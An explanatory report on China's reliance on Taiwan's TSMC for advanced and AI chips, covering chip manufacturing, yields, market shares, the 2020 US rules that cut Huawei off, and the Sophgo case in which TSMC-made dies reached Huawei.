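# China's dependence on Taiwan and TSMC for advanced chips

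## How advanced chips are made and what China gets from Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, including the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Most of its plants are in Taiwan, a self-governing island that the People's Republic of China claims as its own. Chinese companies design capable chips, and for years they could pay TSMC to make them. Since 2020 the United States, whose technology TSMC's plants use, has restricted that business step by step. Meanwhile, the Chinese state has spent heavily on a domestic chip industry. *Semiconductors*, an overview by the Berlin-based China research institute MERICS, puts investment since 2014 at more than 686 billion yuan (€87.5 billion), not counting local subsidies and private money. Chips from Taiwan have still reached China through open orders, inside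 American products, and through buyers that passed them on.

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) credits it with pioneering the dedicated foundry business after its founding in 1987. Chip designers that use a foundry don't have to build a modern plant of their own, which would cost many billions of dollars. Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Broadcom all send their designs to TSMC.

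### From a design to a server

Blackwell is an AI processor designed by the American company Nvidia. To design such a chip, engineers first describe in code what it must do and test that description in simulation. Software then helps them turn the description into a layout, a map of billions of transistors (electrical switches) and the wiring between them. The layout has to fit one process node, which is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, such as 7nm or 5nm, and a smaller number means a newer generation. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* notes that the number does not measure every feature on the chip. Blackwell uses a 4nm variant that TSMC counts in its 5nm generation, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*.

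TSMC prints the layout on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 millimetres (12 inches) across. Lithography machines project the pattern of one layer onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines etch that pattern into the surface, add metal or insulator, and polish the wafer flat. The process then repeats for the next layer. An advanced wafer spends months in the plant. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that Chinese factories cannot buy.

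Each wafer holds many copies of the same circuit, and a saw cuts it into separate dies. Some of them fail, because one flaw in one layer can ruin a circuit. The share that works is the yield. A simple textbook model scatters defects at random over the wafer, which gives a yield of

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose a process leaves 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A phone chip of 1 cm² then yields about 90%, and an AI die of 8 cm² about 45%. Roughly 65 of the large dies fit on a wafer, so the foundry gets 29 good ones. If the defect density doubles, the phone chip still yields 82%, but the AI die drops to 20%, or 13 good dies from a wafer that costs just as much to process. Designers soften the loss by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty ones. Even so, a foundry with an immature process can make phone chips at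 a tolerable cost long before it can do the same with large AI dies.

A bare processor die is of little use for AI, because its calculations need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory dies so closely that they work as one chip. Blackwell, for example, combines two large processor dies with several HBM stacks. TSMC's main packaging method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), sets these parts side by side on a layer of very fine wiring and mounts the whole assembly on a base.

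Packaging also gets around a limit of lithography, which can expose only a certain maximum area at once. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that the company already mass-produces packages five times that area and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

Outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) usually handle simpler packaging, and China is strong in this business. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) puts the combined share of firms based in Taiwan and China at over 70% of the OSAT market, and MERICS describes China as a leader in assembly, testing and packaging. That strength does not automatically extend to AI processors, for which TSMC sells advanced packaging together with the wafer. Counterpoint Research (2026) argues that process technology alone no longer decides who wins these orders, because customers also need packaging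 capacity at scale.

Server makers then mount the packaged processors on boards, and data-centre operators connect the servers into clusters. Cluster design also affects total computing power, so an operator with weaker chips can partly compensate by using more of them and faster links.

### Why a designer cannot quickly change foundry

Another foundry could not use a finished Blackwell layout, because a layout is drawn for one foundry's process. Before layout work starts, the foundry gives its customer a design kit for that process, with the permitted spacing of every feature and electrical models of the transistors. The designer then builds the chip from small ready-made circuits and larger licensed blocks, such as memory interfaces, that suppliers have drawn for that process. The spacing rules, transistor models and circuit layouts can all differ between two foundries, even if both sell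 a "5nm" process.

A designer that moves a chip to another foundry can keep the code that describes the chip's logic but has to redo most of the later work. Engineers must redo the layout, recheck the timing of the signals, replace the licensed blocks and buy a new set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern of each layer. Then they wait months for the first wafers, and if they find a fault, they correct it and wait again. For a leading-edge processor, a reasonable guess is that the move takes at least a year.

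Customers therefore commit early. TSMC does not expect volume production on its A14 node until 2028, but Wei said in October 2026 that more customers had already joined its development than had joined the 2nm node's at the same stage.

Spare capacity elsewhere is also scarce. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) describes TSMC's 4nm, 5nm and 3nm lines as fully booked. Samsung, the second-largest foundry, is still working to raise the yield of its 2nm process. The best process at SMIC, China's largest foundry, is several years older, so a Chinese designer that loses access to TSMC and turns to SMIC must accept a weaker chip or enlarge the die, which lowers yield as described above.

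### TSMC's position and where its plants are

TSMC earned 75% of global foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). Samsung had 6% and SMIC 5%. TrendForce's estimate of TSMC's share in the second quarter was similar, at 72.5%.

These shares cover chips of every generation, so they understate TSMC's share of the most advanced ones. TSMC (2026) reports NT$824 billion in revenue from wafers at 7nm and below in the second quarter of 2026, or 65% of its total revenue. That share of TrendForce's dollar total for TSMC is about $26 billion. Samsung's total foundry revenue for the quarter was $3.3 billion, and SMIC's was a little over $3 billion. Even if all of that had come from chips at 7nm and below, TSMC would have had about 80% of the three companies' combined revenue from such chips. Its actual share must be higher, because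 Samsung and SMIC also sell older generations.

This sum excludes companies that manufacture their own designs, which have become competitive in the most advanced chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first. Neither is yet a large supplier of AI processors to other companies. Market analyst Zavier Wong said of TSMC in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that "every leading AI chip still runs through its factories." This is true of the American chips he presumably had in mind, but SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company.

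Taiwan's share of the advanced output is harder to quantify because the revenue note in TSMC's accounts breaks down sales by node, product and customer, but not by plant. TSMC's construction schedule gives a rough picture. 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) reports that the company is increasing 2nm production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan. In Arizona, it already makes Blackwell chips and chips for AMD and Apple, according to Lahiri's *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (2026). The second Arizona plant, which adds 3nm capacity, will not start volume production until the third quarter of 2027, and a 3nm plant in Japan will follow in 2028.

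For now, Taiwan remains the source of TSMC's 2nm and 3nm wafers, which brought in 41% of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The 5nm generation, which TSMC makes in both Taiwan and Arizona, brought in another 28%. Despite a $265 billion commitment to the United States, most advanced production will not move abroad soon. Over the next few years, TSMC plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

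### Advanced and mature chips

TSMC (2025) defines "advanced" as 7nm and below. Chips made with older processes are called mature, or "legacy", and include most of those in cars, household appliances and industrial machines. China depends far less on Taiwan for legacy chips. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that China holds roughly 30% of the world market for them, as cited in DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026).

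China's mature-node foundries are also busy. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, which TrendForce attributes to early orders for PCs and notebooks, networking chips and a shortage of memory. Hua Hong, the second-largest Chinese foundry, depends on memory and power-management chips, and Nexchip on display-driver chips. Chinese television makers can buy much of what they need at home, but Chinese AI laboratories have no domestic supplier of chips equal to Nvidia's Blackwell, because SMIC's 7nm-class chips are comparable to those TSMC introduced in 2018.

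### What Chinese customers buy from TSMC

TSMC publishes the share of its revenue that comes from customers in mainland China. The whole percentages in the table come from its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), and the decimals are calculated from the amounts in its accounts. The series starts well after Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020.

| Period | TSMC's total revenue (NT$ billion) | Mainland China's share |
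|---|---|---|
| 2024, full year | 2,894 | 11% |
| 2025, full year | 3,809 | 9% |
| 2025, first quarter | 839 | 7.4% |
| 2025, second quarter | 934 | 9.4% |
| 2025, third quarter | 990 | 8% |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,046 | 9% |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,134 | 7.6% |
| 2026, second quarter | 1,270 | 6.0% |

Chinese customers' share of TSMC's revenue shrank in the first half of 2026 because the company's total revenue grew faster than their spending. They paid TSMC NT$163 billion, 9% more than a year before, while total revenue grew by 36%, with American customers supplying most of the increase. Chinese spending fell only in the second quarter, by 12% from the same quarter of 2025, to NT$77 billion (about $2.4 billion), and one quarter is weak evidence of a steady withdrawal. These figures combine advanced and mature chips, so they don't show how many AI processors Chinese customers bought.

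A larger gap arises because TSMC classifies customers mainly by the country of their headquarters. It counts a processor that Nvidia orders and sells to a Chinese internet company under the United States, and one that a Chinese phone maker buys from MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer, under Taiwan. American customers accounted for NT$971 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If 8% of what they bought had ended up in China, inside phones and computers as well as data centres, it would have equalled everything that Chinese customers bought directly from TSMC. The accounts don't show whether the real share was 2% or 15%.

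China relies on TSMC in three ways. The first is direct dependence, in which a Chinese company designs a chip and TSMC makes it. The table shows this trade, which Washington can stop by forbidding TSMC to accept the order, as it did with Huawei.

Indirect dependence means that China uses chips TSMC made for a foreign company. The clearest case is Nvidia's H200, an AI processor a generation older than Blackwell. The United States approved its export to China under strict conditions in January 2026, and MERICS expects such chips to ease China's short-term shortage of computing power. China's access to these chips depends on Nvidia having permission to sell them, and TSMC may never deal with a Chinese customer.

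Chips are diverted through an intermediary when a company orders them in its own name and they reach a buyer the rules exclude. TSMC dies reached Huawei this way through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In TSMC's accounts, payments from an intermediary headquartered in China count towards China's share under the wrong customer's name, while payments from one headquartered in Singapore or Taiwan do not count towards China at all.

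## Huawei loses TSMC in 2020

Huawei was once the clearest case of China's direct dependence on TSMC. Its design subsidiary, HiSilicon, developed processors for phones, mobile networks and AI servers, and TSMC made the most advanced of them. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, four months after the United States issued a rule restricting these sales.

### What Huawei bought

In its annual report for 2019, TSMC said its second-largest customer accounted for 14% of revenue, up from less than 10% the year before. It did not name the customer, but Caixin Global (2020) gives the same 14% for HiSilicon. That share comes to about NT$150 billion. Gizchina's *Huawei Contributed $5.1 Billion In Revenue To TSMC In 2019* (2020) reports that Huawei's contribution grew by more than 80% in one year and attributes part of the growth to stockpiling against further sanctions. Gizchina, a gadget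 site, is a weak source, but its $5.1 billion figure is roughly consistent with TSMC's percentage.

Huawei bought chips from TSMC's newest production lines. It shipped about 240 million phones in 2019, roughly one in six worldwide, and its best models used HiSilicon's Kirin processors. TSMC made these at 7nm in 2019 and made the Kirin 9000 at 5nm in 2020. TSMC also used its 7nm generation to make Huawei's Tiangang chip for 5G base stations and the Ascend 910, Huawei's first large AI processor.

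### How US law reached the chips

The first American measure did not restrict this trade. In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, put Huawei and 68 foreign affiliates on the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled items to listed organisations. BIS added another 46 affiliates in August 2019. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) refers to Huawei's indictment for alleged deceptive acts to evade US law.

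The licence requirement applied only to goods under US jurisdiction. A Kirin chip made in Taiwan was not of American origin and did not contain enough controlled American content to qualify. The foreign direct product rule also extended US law to goods that foreign companies made with US technology. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* traces the rule's background back several decades. But in 2019 the rule covered only military and space items and goods controlled for national security reasons, and only for certain destinations, so it did not apply to an ordinary phone processor. TSMC could therefore keep supplying Huawei without a licence, although American companies needed one.

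On 15 May 2020 BIS added a version of the rule aimed at Huawei. Under the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), a foundry needed a licence if it made a chip to a Huawei design, used essential equipment derived from specified US technology, and knew that the chip was going to Huawei. The rule applied wherever the equipment came from. Testing machines counted too, so a foundry could not avoid the rule by replacing most of its American tools. A separate clause covered designs that HiSilicon had produced with American design software.

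BIS allowed foundries to finish chips already in production if they shipped them before midnight on 14 September, enough time for roughly one production cycle.

The May rule had a large gap because it covered only Huawei's own designs. Huawei could still buy finished processors from MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, which would have them made at TSMC. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Fortune (2020) that he already suspected MediaTek would ship Huawei many more processors. In that case, TSMC would have lost HiSilicon as a customer but continued making chips for Huawei's phones.

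On 17 August, BIS closed that gap by extending the rule to chips made with US-derived equipment "no matter from whose design". Suppliers needed a licence whenever Huawei was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user, or when the chip would go into something Huawei made or ordered.

| In force from | TSMC makes a Kirin chip for Huawei | TSMC makes a MediaTek chip for a Huawei phone |
|---|---|---|
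| 16 May 2019 | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| 15 May 2020 | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| 17 August 2020 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

An industry association asked BIS to exempt some chips made on old processes, such as 28nm and 130nm, but BIS refused. Its policy was to deny licences by default, except for products that could support only 4G or older networks, which it would judge case by case.

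TSMC stopped all shipments to Huawei from 15 September 2020.

### Why a Taiwanese factory obeyed

The United States could press TSMC to obey this American rule, even though TSMC's plants were outside American territory, because the company relied on American suppliers. Counterpoint Research calculated that three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, held more than 40% of the market for chipmaking equipment in 2019. The three largest vendors of chip-design software were also American. A foundry that breaks US export rules risks fines and, at worst, an order that forbids American companies to supply it. Such an order would have cut TSMC off from new American machines, spare parts and service.

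On TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), an analyst asked whether the company could build an advanced plant without American technology in five or ten years. Management replied that this would be extremely difficult and that TSMC was not working on it. Each new node depends on the best tools available, and a foundry that gave up some of them would fall behind its competitors.

TSMC also had more revenue at stake in North America, where customers supplied 59% of its revenue in the last quarter of 2019, about four times HiSilicon's share for that year. TSMC considered applying for a licence to keep supplying Huawei. In June 2020 its chairman, Mark Liu, told shareholders that the company was still trying to judge whether approval was likely or "completely hopeless". It had already stopped taking Huawei's orders, and by July it had no plan to ship after the deadline.

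### The stockpile

Huawei used the months before the deadline to buy as much as it could. According to a Bloomberg report cited in CnTechPost's *TSMC reportedly helped Huawei stockpile 2 million 5G base station chips* (2020), TSMC began expanding production of the Tiangang chip in late 2019 and delivered more than two million before the ban. The order was so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand for 5G.

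TSMC's accounts also show signs of the rush. Its second-largest customer, again unnamed, accounted for 12% of its 2020 revenue, or about NT$160 billion. If that customer was still Huawei, as seems likely, Huawei spent at least as much in eight and a half months as in all of 2019.

Estimates of Huawei's phone-chip stockpile differ by a factor of two. *Huawei Debuts Last Premium Phone Series Under U.S. Sanctions* (Han, 2020) cites an estimate of 15 to 20 million Kirin 9000 chips from the Taiwanese firm Isaiah Research. A telecoms expert whose estimate Counterpoint Research discussed put the stockpile at about 10 million, enough for half a year. Notebookcheck's *Huawei may have only 8.8 million Kirin 9000 SoCs* gives a lower figure, but its source is a social-media leaker. Even 20 million chips would have covered only a month of Huawei's total phone shipments at the 2019 rate, although its cheaper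 phones used other processors. Fortune (2020) cites a Counterpoint analysis that Huawei's chips could run out by March or April 2021.

Huawei was still releasing products with TSMC chips in late 2023. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* describes a teardown of one of them. The laptop's 5nm processor, a relative of the Kirin 9000, was made by TSMC and packaged in the 35th week of 2020, about two weeks before TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei. A 5nm chip in a new Huawei product therefore did not prove that a Chinese factory had made it.

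### What it cost Huawei and TSMC

Huawei's revenue fell from 891.4 billion yuan in 2020 to 636.8 billion in 2021, a drop of about $40 billion. Nearly all of the drop came from the consumer business, which sells its phones. Chinascope's *ESMC* reports that the division's revenue fell 49.6%, and Beijing Review puts its remaining revenue at 243.4 billion yuan. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to expand consumer products* cites Counterpoint figures that show Huawei's share of the world smartphone market falling below 4%. In a market of roughly 1.4 billion phones a year, that is fewer than about 55 million phones, down from 240 million in 2019.

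Losing TSMC directly caused only part of this. Huawei also blamed the pandemic and weaker demand. It had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, so some phones that no longer counted as Huawei's were still on sale under another owner. But Huawei attributed the sale of Honor to the component shortage, so it is hard to count as a separate cause.

Net profit rose by 76% in the same year, to 113.7 billion yuan. *Huawei Logs First Annual Revenue Drop* (Li, 2022) attributes the increase to asset disposals and better efficiency. The disposals included the sale of a phone brand, which was a one-time gain, so the increase is weak evidence that Huawei suffered little harm.

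TechNode (2022) reports that Huawei's revenue from telecoms carriers fell by only 7% in 2021, although Wang had warned in August 2020 that the company would lose the 5G market "very fast" without TSMC. The two million base-station chips probably help to explain why the fall was so small. Network operators also replace their equipment much less often than consumers buy phones, and the newest processor matters less in a base station than in a flagship handset.

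TSMC replaced Huawei's orders almost at once. In July 2020, when it was no longer getting new orders from HiSilicon, TSMC forecast revenue growth of more than 20% for the year in US dollars. By its *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), the forecast was about 30%. Revenue for the year rose 25.2% in Taiwanese dollars, and Zhu (2021) reports that net income rose 50%.

The fourth quarter best shows the effect of losing Huawei, because it was TSMC's first without any shipments to the company. Revenue from China fell by roughly NT$60 billion, from about 23% of TSMC's total in the third quarter to 6%. Total revenue still rose slightly, from NT$356 billion to NT$362 billion, so customers elsewhere must have bought over NT$60 billion more than in the third quarter. The 5nm lines, where analysts had feared unused capacity, went from 8% of wafer revenue to 20%.

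Some of the new demand came from phone makers hoping to take Huawei's sales. Liu had predicted in June that other customers would want the capacity and the phone sales that Huawei left behind, and an analyst on the October call said phone makers were buying aggressively because they assumed Huawei would be "dead next year". TSMC was also lucky in its timing, because the pandemic had raised demand for computers and data centres, 5G phones were arriving, and customers were holding extra stock. In a weak market, the same rule might have left expensive machines idle for several quarters. TSMC's finance chief had said in July that some short-term impact was inevitable.

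The rule hurt Huawei more than TSMC partly because Chinese chip designers depended on TSMC far more than it depended on any one of them. TSMC could use most of the same machines to make another customer's chips, but Huawei had no other foundry for its designs. The rule applied to every foundry with US-derived equipment, including Samsung and SMIC, and SMIC's technology was also too far behind to make a Kirin 9000.

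### What Beijing and other Chinese companies learned

Huawei lost its supply from TSMC after Washington objected, even though TSMC had been willing to serve it and Huawei had been able to pay. Chinese chip designers that relied on TSMC now faced the risk that their supply could be stopped without any hostility from Taiwan, and neither they nor TSMC could remove that risk. Other Chinese companies could see this well before the last shipment. On the July 2020 call, an analyst described many of them stockpiling for fear of being next.

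In January 2021, too late to save Huawei's orders, China adopted a blocking statute that lets Chinese companies seek damages from a multinational if its compliance with foreign law harms them. TSMC listed the statute among its business risks. A lawsuit could have cost TSMC money, but it would still have needed a US licence to supply Huawei. Harsher retaliation would have been awkward for Beijing because other Chinese chip designers, which the US rule did not cover, still relied on TSMC. TSMC planned to expand its Nanjing plant because it expected Chinese demand to grow, but China's share of its revenue has not returned to its earlier level.

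The cut-off made the case for subsidising domestic chipmaking, which Beijing was already doing, much harder to dispute. Huawei spent 142.7 billion yuan on research and development in 2021, or 22.4% of its revenue, and described backup supply networks at several levels. In a letter, its chairman set the goal of building better whole systems, such as computing clusters, rather than the best individual components. This was a sensible aim for a company that could no longer order the best chips. Huawei returned to advanced phone chips in 2023, with SMIC manufacturing them.

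Meanwhile, demand for Huawei's AI processors was growing. By Huawei's count, more than 20 Chinese cities were planning or building AI computing centres, and it was trying to sell them its Ascend chips. It could not legally order the dies for these chips from TSMC, even under another company's name, but the rule required a licence only when the seller knew that Huawei was involved. In 2020, companies had asked BIS how they could trace their customers' supply chains, and BIS referred them to its general guidance on knowing one's customer. TSMC could easily refuse an order from HiSilicon, but it later made dies for an intermediary, and those dies reached Huawei.

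## TSMC dies that reached Huawei through Sophgo

The intermediary was Xiamen Sophgo Technologies, a little-known Chinese chip designer. According to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, it specialised in AI chips for narrow tasks such as video analysis, and the head of Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines, reportedly co-founded it. Sophgo was not on the Entity List, so TSMC could make many kinds of chips for it without a licence, as long as TSMC did not know they were going to Huawei. But certain advanced chips needed a licence for any customer in China. One of Sophgo's orders was for a large 7nm AI die.

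### How the orders came to light

In October 2024, TechInsights took apart at least one of Huawei's best AI accelerators and found that TSMC had made the Ascend 910B processor inside. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) attributes this to people familiar with the unpublished teardown. Earlier reports had named SMIC as the manufacturer.

The teardown alone didn't prove that anyone had broken the rules. Huawei had stockpiled TSMC chips in 2020, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* raised the possibility that this one was also made before the cut-off. That became much less likely once Reuters reported that the die matched a chip Sophgo had ordered from TSMC.

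TSMC states in its 2024 annual report that in October of that year it told the American and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip it made for a customer might have reached a restricted company. According to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware, TSMC notified them after TechInsights' discovery, so it does not appear to have found the problem through its own checks. It then suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at 7nm or below that could be used for AI, the first of several new restrictions. The department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

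Sophgo said in a statement that it had never had any direct or indirect business with Huawei, according to Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. The teardown alone cannot refute this, because a matching design doesn't show who passed the dies on. But the US government evidently did not believe Sophgo, and an unnamed Taiwanese official told the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei.

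TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. The first claim is consistent with the Sophgo orders if "supplied" means "sold directly to".

### How many dies Huawei received

The lowest of the main estimates comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites unnamed government officials who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. This figure is a minimum, so it is compatible with the higher estimates.

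Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC made nearly 3 million chips to the design Sophgo had ordered, but said only that they "likely" ended up with Huawei (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, give 2.9 million dies and say that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers through Sophgo. They count the dies in 800,000 single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million two-die 910Cs, with no allowance for packaging losses.

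Patel's research firm, SemiAnalysis, had taken a very different view in autumn 2024. It wrote that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of advanced wafers through Sophgo and other Chinese designers, far fewer than the tens of thousands that SMIC had processed for the 910B.

The die's size gives a rough check on these claims. SemiWiki quotes a CSIS estimate that a wafer holds roughly 80 Ascend 910B dies, each 666 mm². Even if every die worked, 2.9 million dies would take about 36,000 wafers. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield formula given earlier implies that 51% of dies work, which raises the total to about 71,000 wafers. The firm's estimate therefore rose from thousands of wafers to tens of thousands.

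At $500 million in total, those wafers would have cost between $7,000 and $14,000 each, which is plausible for 7nm. But in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Patel called the $500 million figure an allegation he had not been able to validate personally.

In July 2026 the American congresswoman Young Kim also gave a figure of about 3 million chips, which she credited to TechInsights. It's unclear how many of these estimates are independent. Two to three million is a reasonable range, and the upper half seems more likely because the only lower figure is a minimum.

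### From dies to finished processors

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's successor to the 910B, combines two 910B dies in one package. Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that about 75% of 910Cs survived the packaging process.

| Dies from TSMC | 910Cs if none fail | 910Cs if 75% survive |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 750,000 |
| 2.5 million | 1.25 million | 940,000 |
| 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.09 million |

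Even the smallest of these stocks was valuable to Huawei. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, reportedly found that a 910C delivered about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running a finished model, but considered it unattractive for training. By that measure, 750,000 910Cs would equal about 450,000 H100s. They would fill about 1,950 of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems, which each link 384 processors. Patel and colleagues calculate that one such system has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-processor GB200 system but draws about four times as much electricity.

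Huawei used the dies in both the 910C and the single-die 910B. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecasts 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Huawei would have needed roughly 2.4 to 3 million dies to produce that many over the two years, depending on the mix of models in 2024 and the number of 910Bs lost in packaging. A stock of 2.9 million dies could have covered almost all of this, and a stock of 2 million at least two-thirds.

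SMIC was also making Ascend dies, and Huawei may have kept some TSMC dies for 2026, so TSMC's actual share could be lower, but teardowns suggest that it was high. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. They don't say how many chips were examined or how the buyers chose them, so the buyers could easily have missed a minority with SMIC dies. Still, these results would be unlikely if SMIC had made most of the dies in the chips on sale. TSMC probably made most of the dies in the Chinese-designed processors that Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 as China's alternative to Nvidia.

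TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. Notebookcheck reports that they found a TSMC die and older high-bandwidth memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer or more advanced product. That is what one would expect if Huawei was still using up its stock, and the teardown is not evidence that TSMC was still supplying it.

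In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, by about June 2026. That forecast depends on how fast Huawei was using them. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). If Huawei made only 300,000 in 2025, it used some 900,000 fewer dies than the SemiAnalysis figure implies, and the stock could have lasted well beyond June. A shortage of foreign memory could also have left dies unused.

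Huawei's next design suggests that it was preparing to do without TSMC. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, instead of two of about 665 mm². Epoch AI expects the 950 to rely much more on SMIC and thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield.

### What a foundry can learn from a design

A foundry's engineers can use a customer's layout to measure the die's area, estimate the number of transistors and often recognise repeated blocks of memory or arithmetic circuits. TSMC's engineers could therefore see that Sophgo's chip was a large AI processor. But the layout doesn't show who designed the chip or who will eventually buy it. Some designers print their initials on a die, but a designer that wants to hide its identity can leave them off.

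TSMC relies on the customer for the rest. It requires customers to state what a product is for and how export law classifies it, and will not ship without the classification. This catches careless customers, but a customer can get around it by making a false declaration. After production, the dies may pass through packaging companies, distributors and server makers that TSMC does not control. In Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025), the company says its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of who uses its chips.

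This defence has considerable merit, but Sophgo's order had warning signs that did not depend on tracing the dies. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* points out that the die had tens of billions of transistors, which made it difficult and expensive to develop, yet it came from an obscure company with ties to a maker of mining machines. Tens of thousands of wafers was also an oddly large order for a specialist in video analysis, and TSMC could have asked who was buying the finished products.

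TSMC also had an unusual advantage because it had made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the cut-off and could, in principle, have compared the layout of Sophgo's chip with its old files. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* describes Sophgo's chip as closely resembling the 910. A competent designer can rearrange a layout enough to defeat a simple comparison, but a close resemblance should have prompted questions.

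However, Bitmain depended on TSMC for its own chips, and heise online thought Bitmain was unlikely to risk that relationship. This may have made Sophgo, which was linked to Bitmain, seem like a safe customer to TSMC.

TSMC became more cautious after the affair. In early 2025 it dropped PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, after an internal investigation raised concerns about possible breaches of export controls. But Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has continued to use shell companies to get network switch chips and a 5nm server processor from TSMC. The server processor could also have come from a stockpile from 2020.

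### The investigation of TSMC

The US Commerce Department investigated TSMC's work for Sophgo. In April 2025, sources told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. That figure is based on a rule allowing fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so it implies orders of at least $500 million. SemiAnalysis published its $500 million estimate eight days later, and the two figures may share a source.

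TSMC could have broken the rules by supplying Huawei, or by making certain advanced chips for any Chinese customer without a licence. Whether supplying Huawei was a violation depends largely on what TSMC knew or should have known. Heim argued that, given the chip's AI design, TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China. If he is right, Huawei's concealment would be a weak defence to a licensing violation, because TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese.

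Reports of a $1 billion fine against TSMC do not fit the enforcement record. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that TSMC was already facing such a fine, and Notebookcheck later reported that it had received one. Reuters had found no public action against TSMC. In February 2026, BIS fined the American equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million, which Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* calls the agency's second-highest penalty in a stand-alone case. The hard-drive maker Seagate had agreed to pay a larger penalty, $300 million, in 2023, so BIS could not already have fined TSMC $1 billion.

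The case still appears unsettled. 聯合新聞網 reported that Kim raised the TSMC-made chips at a July 2026 House hearing with Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who heads BIS. Kessler replied that making advanced AI chips for front companies of restricted countries was certainly a violation and that the United States could investigate it. Its article mentions no charge against TSMC and no settlement.

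Earlier cases give some idea of what a settlement might cost. All three companies in the table supplied restricted Chinese buyers without the required licences. The figures for the German company Bosch come from Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). The last column applies each ratio to orders worth $500 million.

| Company | Value of goods | Penalty | Penalty as share of value | Same share of $500 million |
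|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | $136 million |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million | $252 million | 200% | $1 billion |
| Bosch, 2026 | $72 million | $36 million | 50% | $250 million |

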